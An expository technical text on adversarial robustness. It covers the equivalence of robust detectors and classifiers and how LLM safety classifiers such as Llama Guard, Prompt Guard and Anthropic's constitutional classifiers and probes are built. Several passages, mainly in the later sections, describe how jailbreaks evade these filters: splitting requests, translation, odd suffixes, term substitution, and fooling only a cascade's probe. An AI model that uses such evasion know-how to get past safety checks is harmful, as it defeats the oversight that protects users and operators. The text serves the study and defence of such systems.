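Without the condition on $x$, a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95 of 100 natural images. For 30 of those 95, an attacker can find a nearby image that the classifier mislabels. Its risk is 5% and its robust risk is 35%. A detector built around this classifier still labels the 95 natural images correctly, and for 20 of the 30 vulnerable ones it rejects every nearby image that the classifier mislabels. The detector's robust risk with the reject option is 15%. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust risk, so the reject option raises it from 65% to 85%.

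### Building a classifier from a detector

The theorem starts from a detector $f$ with risk $\alpha$ and robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$, where $d$ can be any metric. From $f$ one can build a classifier $g$ with risk at most $\alpha$ and robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given an image $x'$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $x'$. If $f$ gives a label, output that label.
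2. If $f$ rejects $x'$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for an image $z$ that $f$ accepts, and output the label $f(z)$.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

On natural images, $g$ copies $f$ whenever $f$ gives a label, so its risk cannot exceed $\alpha$. For the robust risk, suppose that $g$ fails on a natural image $x$. Some image $x'$ with $d(x,x')\le\epsilon/2$ then gets a wrong label from $g$. Whichever step produced that label, $f$ fails on $x$ too:

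- **Step 1.** The detector itself gave the wrong label to $x'$, which lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
- **Step 2.** The detector gave the wrong label to $z$. By the triangle inequality, $d(x,z)\le d(x,x')+d(x',z)\le\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$, so $z$ also lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
- **Step 3.** The detector rejects every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$. The natural image $x$ is one of these, and rejecting a natural image is a failure.

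Since $g$ fails only where $f$ fails, its robust risk at $\epsilon/2$ is at most $\beta$.

An example on the number line shows why the distance halves. Suppose natural inputs of class A lie at 0 and those of class B at 10, and the detector labels everything within 1 of these points A or B and rejects the rest. An attacker starting from 0 has to move at least 9 to get the label B, so the detector is robust at distance 8. If the attacker moves the input to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only near 0, and correctly answers A. If the attacker moves the input to 6, the detector still rejects it, but the classifier searches from 2 to 10, finds only accepted inputs labeled B, and answers incorrectly. The detector can therefore recognize tampering at distances where the classifier can no longer recover the original class.

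### From a classifier back to a detector

A second theorem is the converse of the first. Given a classifier with robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector whose risk and robust risk at distance $\epsilon$ are both at most $\beta$. The detector runs the classifier on $x'$ and then searches the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that gets a different label. If it finds one, it rejects $x'$. Otherwise, it outputs the classifier's label for $x'$.

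Suppose the detector accepts an $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and gives it a wrong label. Every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ must then have the same wrong label. One of these is the midpoint between $x$ and $x'$, which also lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier was not robust on $x$. Such midpoints exist under the usual distances between images, but not under some other metrics.

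Unlike the first construction, the new detector gives up some clean accuracy (accuracy on natural images) to achieve this. It rejects any natural image that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and found a mean accuracy of 87% on natural images and 53% under attack. A detector built from an average classifier in that survey would correctly label only about half of all natural images.

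A practical version of this detector can use a certified classifier, which can prove for some images that no change within a given distance alters the label. The detector rejects every image for which the proof fails. It may reject more images than necessary, because a proof can fail even when the label is stable.

### Five copies of one bit

The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. A sender can protect a single bit by transmitting it five times, as 00000 or 11111. These two strings are the codewords, and a receiver who gets any other string knows that an error occurred in transmission.

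| Bits flipped in 00000 | Received | Can the receiver detect the error? | Nearest codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10000 | yes | 00000, correct |
| 2 | 11000 | yes | 00000, correct |
| 3 | 11100 | yes | 11111, wrong |
| 4 | 11110 | yes | 11111, wrong |
| 5 | 11111 | no | 11111, wrong |

The code detects up to four errors and corrects up to two. In general, if at least $m$ flips separate any two codewords, the receiver can detect $m-1$ errors and correct half as many, rounded down. The receiver corrects errors by choosing the nearest codeword, a procedure called minimum distance decoding.

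Tramèr's classifier does much the same with images. The natural image corresponds to the codeword and the adversarial image to the damaged message, and the classifier searches nearby images for one the detector accepts. Searching two codewords is trivial, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to four brightness steps in either direction, the search covers up to $9^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. When the detector is a neural network, no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an image it accepts.

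### A plausibility test for detectors

Tramèr compares two invented defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% when no colour value changes by more than 4/255 of its range. Defence B can also reject inputs, and its claimed robust accuracy is 90% at 8/255. The best real classifier at the time reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would distrust the claim for A. By the theorem, the claim for B implies the claim for A if we ignore computing time, though it sounds more modest because detection is supposed to be easy.

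He applied this comparison to 14 published detectors. Some papers gave the robust accuracy directly. For the others he added up the possible errors:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)\le \text{FPR}+\text{FNR}+R(f)$$

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses, and $R(f)$ here is the share of natural images that the underlying classifier gets wrong. The sum may count one image twice, so subtracting it from 100% tends to understate the robust accuracy implied by the designers' claims. For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had a 20% false positive rate, missed 19% of attacks at an $L_2$ distance of 4, and used a classifier with a 5% error rate. The detector's robust accuracy would therefore be at least $100-20-19-5=56\%$. At distance 2, the best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10%.

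For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier would have beaten the best real classifier in the comparison. The worked example is a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues (2019), with a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half the distance, 1.45, where the best real classifier, published in 2021, had 30%. The other claims in the table come from teams led by Feinman, Lee, Li, Roth and Jha. Feinman's detectors were among the ten that Carlini and Wagner evaded.

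| Detector | Images | Distance | Claimed robust accuracy with a reject option | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Feinman and colleagues (2017) | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues (2018) | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
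| Roth and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues (2019) | ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

The count of 12 comes with caveats. A few of the margins are small, such as Feinman's 43% against 36%, and the comparison classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, dated from 2019. Most designers had also tested only against static attacks. Tramèr read their results as claims about the worst case because they had concluded from such tests that their detectors were robust. None of the 14 papers mentioned that its results implied a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr compares this omission with a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looks for in supposed mathematical breakthroughs: the method seems to prove something much stronger, and the paper never discusses it.

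A detector can pass the test and still be weak. The detector from Roth's team checks how an image's logits react to noise. It passed the test because its claimed performance implied nothing extraordinary, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero in 2020. Readers can use the test only to identify which claims to doubt before anyone has found the attack.

### Robust accuracy since 2021

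The 30% figure is five years old, and no newer figure directly replaces it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, tracks $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10 only at a distance of 0.5. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 86% at that distance in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The detector by Miller's team would imply 75% at nearly three times that distance.

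Progress is easier to follow for $L_\infty$ attacks at 8/255. In 2021, the team behind the 30% classifier reached 64.6% there without extra photographs and 66.6% with them. The top entry on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 73.7%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. A variant called MeanSparse scored 75.3% on AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks, but only 73.1% once the attack took account of its design. Wu and colleagues reported 75.0% in their own test with AutoAttack. A gain of some nine or ten points in about four years is real progress, but it isn't enough to support the results of the more ambitious detectors. The detector by Lee's team implies 81% at 10/255 and the one by Li's team 80% at 13/255. Both figures are above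 the best results at 8/255, even though larger limits are at least as hard for any classifier, since the attacker can still choose small changes.

### What an impractical classifier can prove

A defender of detectors could object that the theorem only produces a classifier too slow to run in practice. The theorem does not rule out efficient detectors for distances at which every robust classifier is impractically slow. If such detectors may exist, a strong detector would imply nothing surprising. Robust detectors may also be easier to train than robust classifiers. Some proofs show that learning a robust classifier is computationally hard for certain artificial data, but these proofs do not carry over to detectors.

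Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. Robust classifiers seem to lack data instead. For one artificial task, theorists have proved that a robust classifier needs more training examples however much computing power it has. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is in generalizing to new images. The constructed classifier gets no new data, because it uses the finished detector unchanged and spends its extra computing time only on labelling inputs. If a detector's results imply record robustness, then either its designers have overcome the shortage of data or they tested it with too weak an attack. The second is far more likely given how simple many of these detectors are, but that is a judgement about current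 knowledge and not a proof.

Bartoldson and colleagues have since measured how much computing power helps. They trained classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results. Their record-setting model used 300 million synthetic images and scored about three percentage points higher than earlier ones. Extending the curves, they estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. More computing power therefore helps, at least when combined with more training images, but progress is very slow. This evidence is indirect because it concerns computing power used during training, whereas the constructed classifier needs it afterwards.

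Their curves level off near 90%. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly a tenth of these images no longer matched their original label. Robust risk treats the original label as correct for every image within distance $\epsilon$, which is false if $\epsilon$ is too large. For example, Raghuram's team tested their digit detector at an $L_2$ distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance an attacker can often just replace one digit with another.

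The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection either. Because the two tasks are equivalent, a better robust classifier should also yield a better detector, though again perhaps a slow one. The impossibility results for filters come from other work, in cryptography and computability theory.

Certified defences show that the option to reject inputs helps. Their robust accuracy is proven, so a weak attack cannot inflate it. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr found had 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. The detector thus handled perturbations twice as large with nearly the same accuracy, and it ran efficiently. Tramèr notes that this match is weaker evidence than it seems, since unlimited computing time would make certification itself easier. But it is consistent with the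 factor of two, and no detector in the comparison provably exceeded that factor. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) applies his result to classifiers that both reject inputs and adapt to the unlabelled test data, and derives that they need fewer training examples.

The proof also requires a true metric. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch, a sticker-like area that an attacker may fill freely, by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Suppose one change fills a 5 by 5 square in the top left corner of a 32 by 32 image, and a second fills another in the bottom right. Each covers 25 pixels, but the smallest rectangle that contains both covers all 1,024. This violates the triangle inequality, which step 2 of the proof relies on.

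### Prompts and edit distance

Edit distance provides a metric for text, which has no pixel values. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the smallest number of token deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one text into another. With all three operations allowed, the first theorem applies unchanged, so a text detector that withstands any ten edits yields a classifier that withstands any five. The search is still enormous, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, more than $10^{31}$ texts differ from a 100-token prompt by exactly five substitutions. The converse also applies to text if $\epsilon$ is an even number, because a text halfway along the shortest series of edits can serve as the midpoint.

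Huang and colleagues point out that the distance is not symmetric if an attacker may insert tokens but not delete them. If an attacker inserts 20 tokens into a request, no further insertions can restore the original. This matters because step 3 of the proof relies on finding the original within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered version.

Certified classifiers exist for text too. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes tokens at random many times, classifies what remains each time, and combines the results. Texts that differ by a few edits are often identical after the deletions, so one can prove that no change of up to $r$ edits alters the label. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the method from two classes to many, and Huang and colleagues adjust the share of deleted tokens to the length of the text. All three guarantees hold only up to a fixed number of edits.

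A jailbreak has no such limit. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, observe that the added text can be longer than the request itself. A user can also translate the request or rewrite every sentence. A radius large enough to include these changes would be useless, because $n$ substitutions can turn any $n$-token prompt into any other, including a harmless one. Small edits can also change a prompt's meaning. Two substitutions turn "write a story about a poisoning" into "write a plan for a poisoning". The theorem therefore applies to a safety classifier when the number of edits is limited, but it reveals little about one when users can reword prompts freely.

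One could try to replace the radius with the set of all prompts that make the same request. Tramèr does not consider this case, but his argument adapts to it easily. Suppose a detector labels the original prompt correctly and either rejects each rewording or labels it correctly. A classifier can then search the rewordings of any prompt it receives until the detector accepts one, and copy that label. The classifier is robust over the same set of prompts as the detector, with no halving of the distance, because a rewording of a rewording still makes the same request. But the search requires a list of all prompts with the same meaning, and someone who could produce that list would have little need for the classifier.

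### Blocking is already the right answer

The reject option works differently for a safety classifier, though this is an inference from Tramèr's definitions and not a result he published. When someone alters a photograph of a panda, an image classifier can answer "panda", answer "gibbon" or reject the image. Rejecting is useful because it avoids the wrong answer without requiring the right one. A system with a safety classifier already blocks whatever the classifier labels "harmful". If the classifier could also reject a prompt as suspicious, the system would have to block that prompt too for the rejection to protect anyone. For a harmful request, rejection would therefore have the same result as the correct label and add no new safe outcome.

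In symbols, let $f$ be a safety classifier with a reject option, and let $h$ be the same classifier with every rejection relabelled:

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}\text{allowed} & \text{if } f(x)=\text{allowed}\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f(x)\in\{\text{harmful},\bot\}\end{cases}$$

Two error rates describe $h$. One is the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get past it:

$$M^{\epsilon}(h)=\Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\epsilon \text{ has } h(x')=\text{allowed}\ \big|\ x \text{ is harmful}\big]$$

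The other is the ordinary false positive rate. If $f$ is robust on a harmful request, it outputs "harmful" or $\bot$ on every altered version within $\epsilon$, and $h$ blocks them all. So $M^{\epsilon}(h)$ is at most the robust risk of $f$ on harmful requests. The false positive rate of $h$ equals the risk of $f$ on harmless prompts, since $f$ fails on a harmless prompt exactly when it rejects the prompt or labels it harmful.

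So a robust detector of harmful requests is also a robust classifier of them, at the full distance $\epsilon$ and without any search. Rejecting inputs might double the distance at which an image classifier is robust, but it gives a safety classifier no such gain. An operator could still respond more mildly to doubtful prompts, for example with a clarifying question or a human review. That makes a false positive less annoying for a harmless user, but an attacker still has to find a prompt that the classifier allows.

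The remaining problem is one-sided robust classification, in which the label "harmful" has to survive every change an attacker can make, but the label "allowed" only has to be right on ordinary prompts. This is enough because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a user has little to gain from making a harmless prompt look harmful. A third party who wanted to disrupt the service might benefit from doing so. The one-sided problem is easier than robust image classification, where an attacker may want to move an image out of any class. The thresholds in *RS-Del* similarly let a designer give up robustness for one class to gain it for another.

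Kumar and colleagues use this one-sidedness in a method called erase-and-check. It erases up to $d$ tokens from a prompt in every permitted way, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has added no more than $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method must flag the altered prompt whenever the filter would flag the original. Like Tramèr's classifier, it searches the neighbourhood of an input for one that determines the result, but here any flagged neighbour is enough. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 tokens added at the end, it provably caught 92% of a set of harmful prompts and correctly passed 97% of harmless ones.

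The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a 100-token prompt and $d=20$, it is about 20 if the tokens come at the end, about 2,000 if they form one unbroken block at an unknown place, and more than $10^{20}$ if they can be scattered anywhere. Each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake, so Kumar and colleagues also included shortened versions of harmless prompts when they trained a second, smaller filter. The guarantee holds only if the attacker leaves the original request intact inside the longer prompt, so it does not cover reworded requests.

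## What a safety classifier detects, and why it can be fooled

Erase-and-check is only as good as the filter inside it, which has to recognise the original harmful request. That kind of filter checks whether the content of a text is harmful. Other filters look for signs that someone has manipulated the text to attack the model, as the detectors of 2017 did with images. A filter built for one of these tasks can fail completely at the other.

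### Looking for signs of an attack

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt is as ordinary language. A language model gives each token $x_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a prompt with $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary sentences score low, while a string of random characters can score in the thousands. The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. It is suited to detecting one type of attack, in which an automated search adds an unreadable string to a harmful request.

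Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier with 86 million parameters, learns from examples what attacks look like. It flags prompts that resemble jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in material the language model will read). Grosse's classifier learned its extra class for adversarial images from examples in much the same way.

Both filters are detectors in the sense of 2017, whereas a safety classifier labels content. Four kinds of prompt separate them:

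| Prompt | A detector of odd text | A safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A plain harmful request | passes it | flags it |
| The same request with an odd string added | flags it | flags it, unless the string misleads the classifier |
| A harmless request with the same odd string | flags it | passes it |
| A harmful request in innocent words | passes it | flags it only if the classifier recognises the meaning |

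The detector doesn't stop someone who plainly asks for something harmful, so the guarded model has to refuse. It also blocks a harmless user who pastes in a garbled file. The safety classifier should handle both cases correctly, but a harmful request phrased in innocent words is difficult for either filter to catch.

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran a set of known attacks against filters guarding the language model Llama 3. The table shows the share of attack prompts that each filter let through. The Llama Guard tested is the original 2023 version, and WildGuard is a later safety classifier of similar design.

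| Attack | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 100% | 0% | 56% | 3% |
| Harmful requests with an unreadable string | 62% | 8% | 39% | 2% |
| Harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts | 100% | 94% | 84% | 50% |
| Harmful questions in Bengali | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% |

Wang's team set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in a benchmark, so the filter could not catch such requests. It caught only some of the unreadable strings. But it had the lowest false positive rate of all the filters on harmless questions that sound toxic, presumably because the topic hardly affects its score. A filter that used a language model to judge whether a prompt was harmful wrongly flagged 22% of these questions.

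Prompt Guard flagged every jailbreak from the internet but none of the Bengali questions, which were unusual only in their language. Its failure resembles that of the detector that relied on grey values at the border of the MNIST digits. Both detected a by-product of certain attacks, so they miss attacks that lack it.

WildGuard's better results need careful interpretation. According to *Opir* (2026), its 92,000 training examples deliberately include jailbreaks, so it may partly detect the style of an attack rather than the harm in the request. Whether a filter detects harmful content or manipulation depends on its training examples, and its name may not show which it detects.

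### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built a safety classifier by fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general language model, on a fairly small set of labelled examples. For each check, the surrounding software puts the conversation and a list of hazard categories into a template. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, as Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page describes.

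The written verdict is a yes or a no, but the model also provides a score. Before it writes the first word, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If "safe" and "unsafe" take nearly all the probability, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}+e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. If the "unsafe" logit is higher by 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is lower by 2, the score is 0.12. Carlini and Wagner's loss for image classifiers was also a gap between logits. In this respect, the classifier gives an attacker the same kind of target as an image network, even though its output looks like a written judgement.

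Because the hazard list is part of the template, an operator can change categories without retraining the model. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* model card lists 14 categories, including "specialized advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice. A bank that wants its chatbot to explain mortgages would have to drop or rewrite that category. "Harmful" here means "against the policy in the template", so an answer that is harmful under one policy may be allowed under another.

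Meta built the second version of Llama Guard on Llama 3 and gave it a longer hazard list, in line with a standard from the industry consortium MLCommons, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). The third version works in eight languages, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* page. The current version, Llama Guard 4, dates from 2025 and can judge text together with several images. Meta started with Llama 4 Scout, a model that sends each token through one shared subnetwork and some of sixteen optional ones. Meta then removed the optional subnetworks and fine-tuned the remaining 12 billion parameters to classify. Every version since 2023 has followed the same basic procedure of reading a conversation and generating a verdict.

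Most open rivals use the same procedure with another base model. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes six well-known guards as instruction-following classifiers with a fixed set of categories. The guards differ mainly in size, languages and how much they write before the verdict. YuFeng-XGuard, which Alibaba released in 2026, accepts user-defined categories as well as its own, according to *TRACE* (2026). Reasoning before the verdict seems to help. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GuardReasoner, which works through the possible harms step by step before it judges a text, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 13.5%, compared with 22.7% for Llama Guard and 23.7% for the model with no guard. But it needed more memory than almost any other filter and added a long delay.

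Other developers have made guards smaller. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guards have between one and nine billion parameters, which makes them slow without a graphics processor. The GLiGuard model has only 300 million. These guards are hard to compare because their designers use different hazard lists, so two guards can classify the same text differently and both be correct by their own rules.

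### Training from written rules

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from a written set of rules called a constitution. Sharma and colleagues wrote one for chemical weapons with two lists. The harmful list covers acquiring, producing and delivering certain restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes the chemistry of cooking and batteries, but also forging money and planning an assassination. Forgery and assassination are plainly harmful, but this classifier is meant to block only help with chemical weapons, and its designers wanted it to learn that limit.

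A language model without safety training then writes requests for every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The team creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. For the prototype, the team also had a language model invent new attacks. The team left these attacks out of the improved version because the supposedly harmless examples among them were so close to the harmful categories that they blurred the boundary.

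Including the harmless list also helped the classifier catch harmful requests, raising robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because the team fixed the share of harmless requests that the classifier could flag. A classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with weapons needs a more lenient threshold to stay within that share, so it misses more attacks. More training data, more kinds of rewording and a larger model also raised the true positive rate.

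The input classifier resembles Llama Guard. A template describes the task and ends in an unfinished sentence, and the score is the probability of the next word. The ban on private codes applies regardless of what they conceal, so a child's harmless secret code would count as harmful. The template also includes an instruction to flag any text that is completely unintelligible to the model.

So constitutional classifiers are partly attack detectors. The rule sacrifices some accuracy on harmless prompts with odd text so that the classifier doesn't have to interpret harmful ones. It doesn't help with harmful prompts that look ordinary. The template includes the example of a conversation about a cake, which could in some circumstances conceal a weapon recipe, but the classifier's instructions are to pass it if nothing looks strange or suspicious. A harmful request with innocent enough wording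 can therefore get through even when the classifier follows its instructions.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

Users expect to see text as the model writes it, which is why the output classifier of Sharma and colleagues gives a score after every token instead of waiting for the complete answer. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and a label $y$, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful, training minimises

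$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum penalises wrong predictions at every position. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the binary cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the model from drifting too far from normal language, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

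Each token gets its own logit $z_\tau$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. Suppose the probabilities for four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. The system stops at the third token, and the lower score at the fourth comes too late to matter. Training has to reflect this, so the team gradually replaced the individual scores with their running maximum:

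$$p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'})+\omega\max_{\tau\le T'}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start made training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token received a correction.

The output classifier's design gives up some accuracy for speed. It attaches a separate score to each token, which makes streaming simpler, but predicting a word, as the input classifier does, worked better in the team's tests. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts the user would have seen harmful information before the output classifier stopped the answer.

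### What the 2026 version adds

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the separate input and output classifiers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text so that the input classifier did not flag it. An attacker could also get the guarded model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the answer looked harmless to the output classifier, which checked the answer without the question.

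In both cases the classifier lacked information that the guarded model had. The team's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then the growing answer in context. It needed no new training method, since the existing input classifier already did this well. In tests, human attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query as with the older pair of classifiers. But the new classifier used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to follow every answer.

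A cascade reduces the compute needed by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade needed about $0.33+0.10=0.43$ times the compute of checking everything with the large classifier. With a more efficient large classifier as well, the total fell to less than a fifth of the compute used by the original exchange classifier.

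The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations. These are the numbers that the model computes anyway while it reads and writes. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe computes

$$p_t=\sigma\big(W^\top\psi_t+b\big)$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. For a mid-sized open model, the team estimates about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on all layers. Even a small separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

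The probe has to cope with labels that apply only to whole exchanges. If a harmless opening leads to a harmful answer, the label "harmful" would teach the probe to distrust the opening too. Cunningham's team therefore averaged the logits over 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed logit $\bar z_t$, and weighted the loss at each position by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

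where $\tau$, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits. If the logit is $-4$ in the opening and 3 in the harmful part, the opening gets a weight of 0.0009 and the harmful part nearly all the rest. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting punishes a single confident false alarm severely, which is appropriate because one alarm stops the whole answer. The averaging also prevents one odd token from triggering a block.

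On some 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier tests with human attackers, the probe did nearly as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the two together did better than either alone. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. In the final system, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges the system combines the logits:

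$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

To defeat the combination of three image detectors that He and colleagues studied, an attacker had to fool all three. In a cascade, an exchange that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the larger classifier, so the attacker needs to fool only the probe and the guarded model. The designers compensate by setting the probe's threshold low, so the probe passes on about 110 times as much traffic as the system finally refuses.

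### Why the threshold cannot simply be tightened

An operator could catch more attacks by flagging everything slightly suspicious, but harmful exchanges are so rare that even a tiny false positive rate makes most flags false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would then produce 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms.

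| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

If an operator starts with a classifier at the lower rate and tightens its threshold until the false positive rate reaches 0.5%, the system blocks about 4,500 more harmless exchanges and catches at most five more harmful ones. An operator guarding against chemical weapons might still accept that trade, but it would be hard to defend for milder harms.

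The prototype by Sharma and colleagues, which put robustness first, refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The improved version, built for the chemical-weapons rules, had a refusal rate only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's. The team tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. The 0.38 figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could easily be quite different.

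Chemists also get far more false alarms than the average over all traffic suggests, while most users never notice the classifier. The improved classifiers blocked another 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions. They wrongly flagged 26% of a set of difficult graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

The abstract of the 2026 paper gives a refusal rate of 0.05%, which its main text compares with the earlier 0.38%. That looks like a more than sevenfold improvement. However, Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt a system of the older type and compared all their designs directly:

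| System | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost, older type = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Most of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073% must have other causes. The two older systems followed different rules, their thresholds were chosen differently, and the 2025 figure came from a much smaller sample.

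The amount of computation fell much further. The fortyfold reduction in the abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most computation, and the reduction relative to the older type is about 29-fold. Sharma's team had reported that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the guarded model. If the rebuilt system added about the same amount, the new one would add less than 1%. Anthropic could use some of the computation it saved to run larger classifiers, but that would not by itself reduce the false alarms that come with a stricter threshold.

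### Four premises

The case that safety classifiers inherit the problem of the image detectors rests on four premises:

1. The classifier is a learned model, and it makes errors that an attacker can look for.
2. The attacker chooses an input after the defender has fixed the classifier.
3. Some inputs fool the classifier and the guarded model together.
4. An attacker can find such inputs at a feasible cost.

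If all four conditions hold, a determined attacker can get harmful results from the guarded system. Without the third, no input that passes the classifier gets harmful results from the model. Without the fourth, the weakness exists but is impractical to exploit. The second depends partly on the operator, who can write new rules and retrain the classifier, although the attacker can then respond to the new version.

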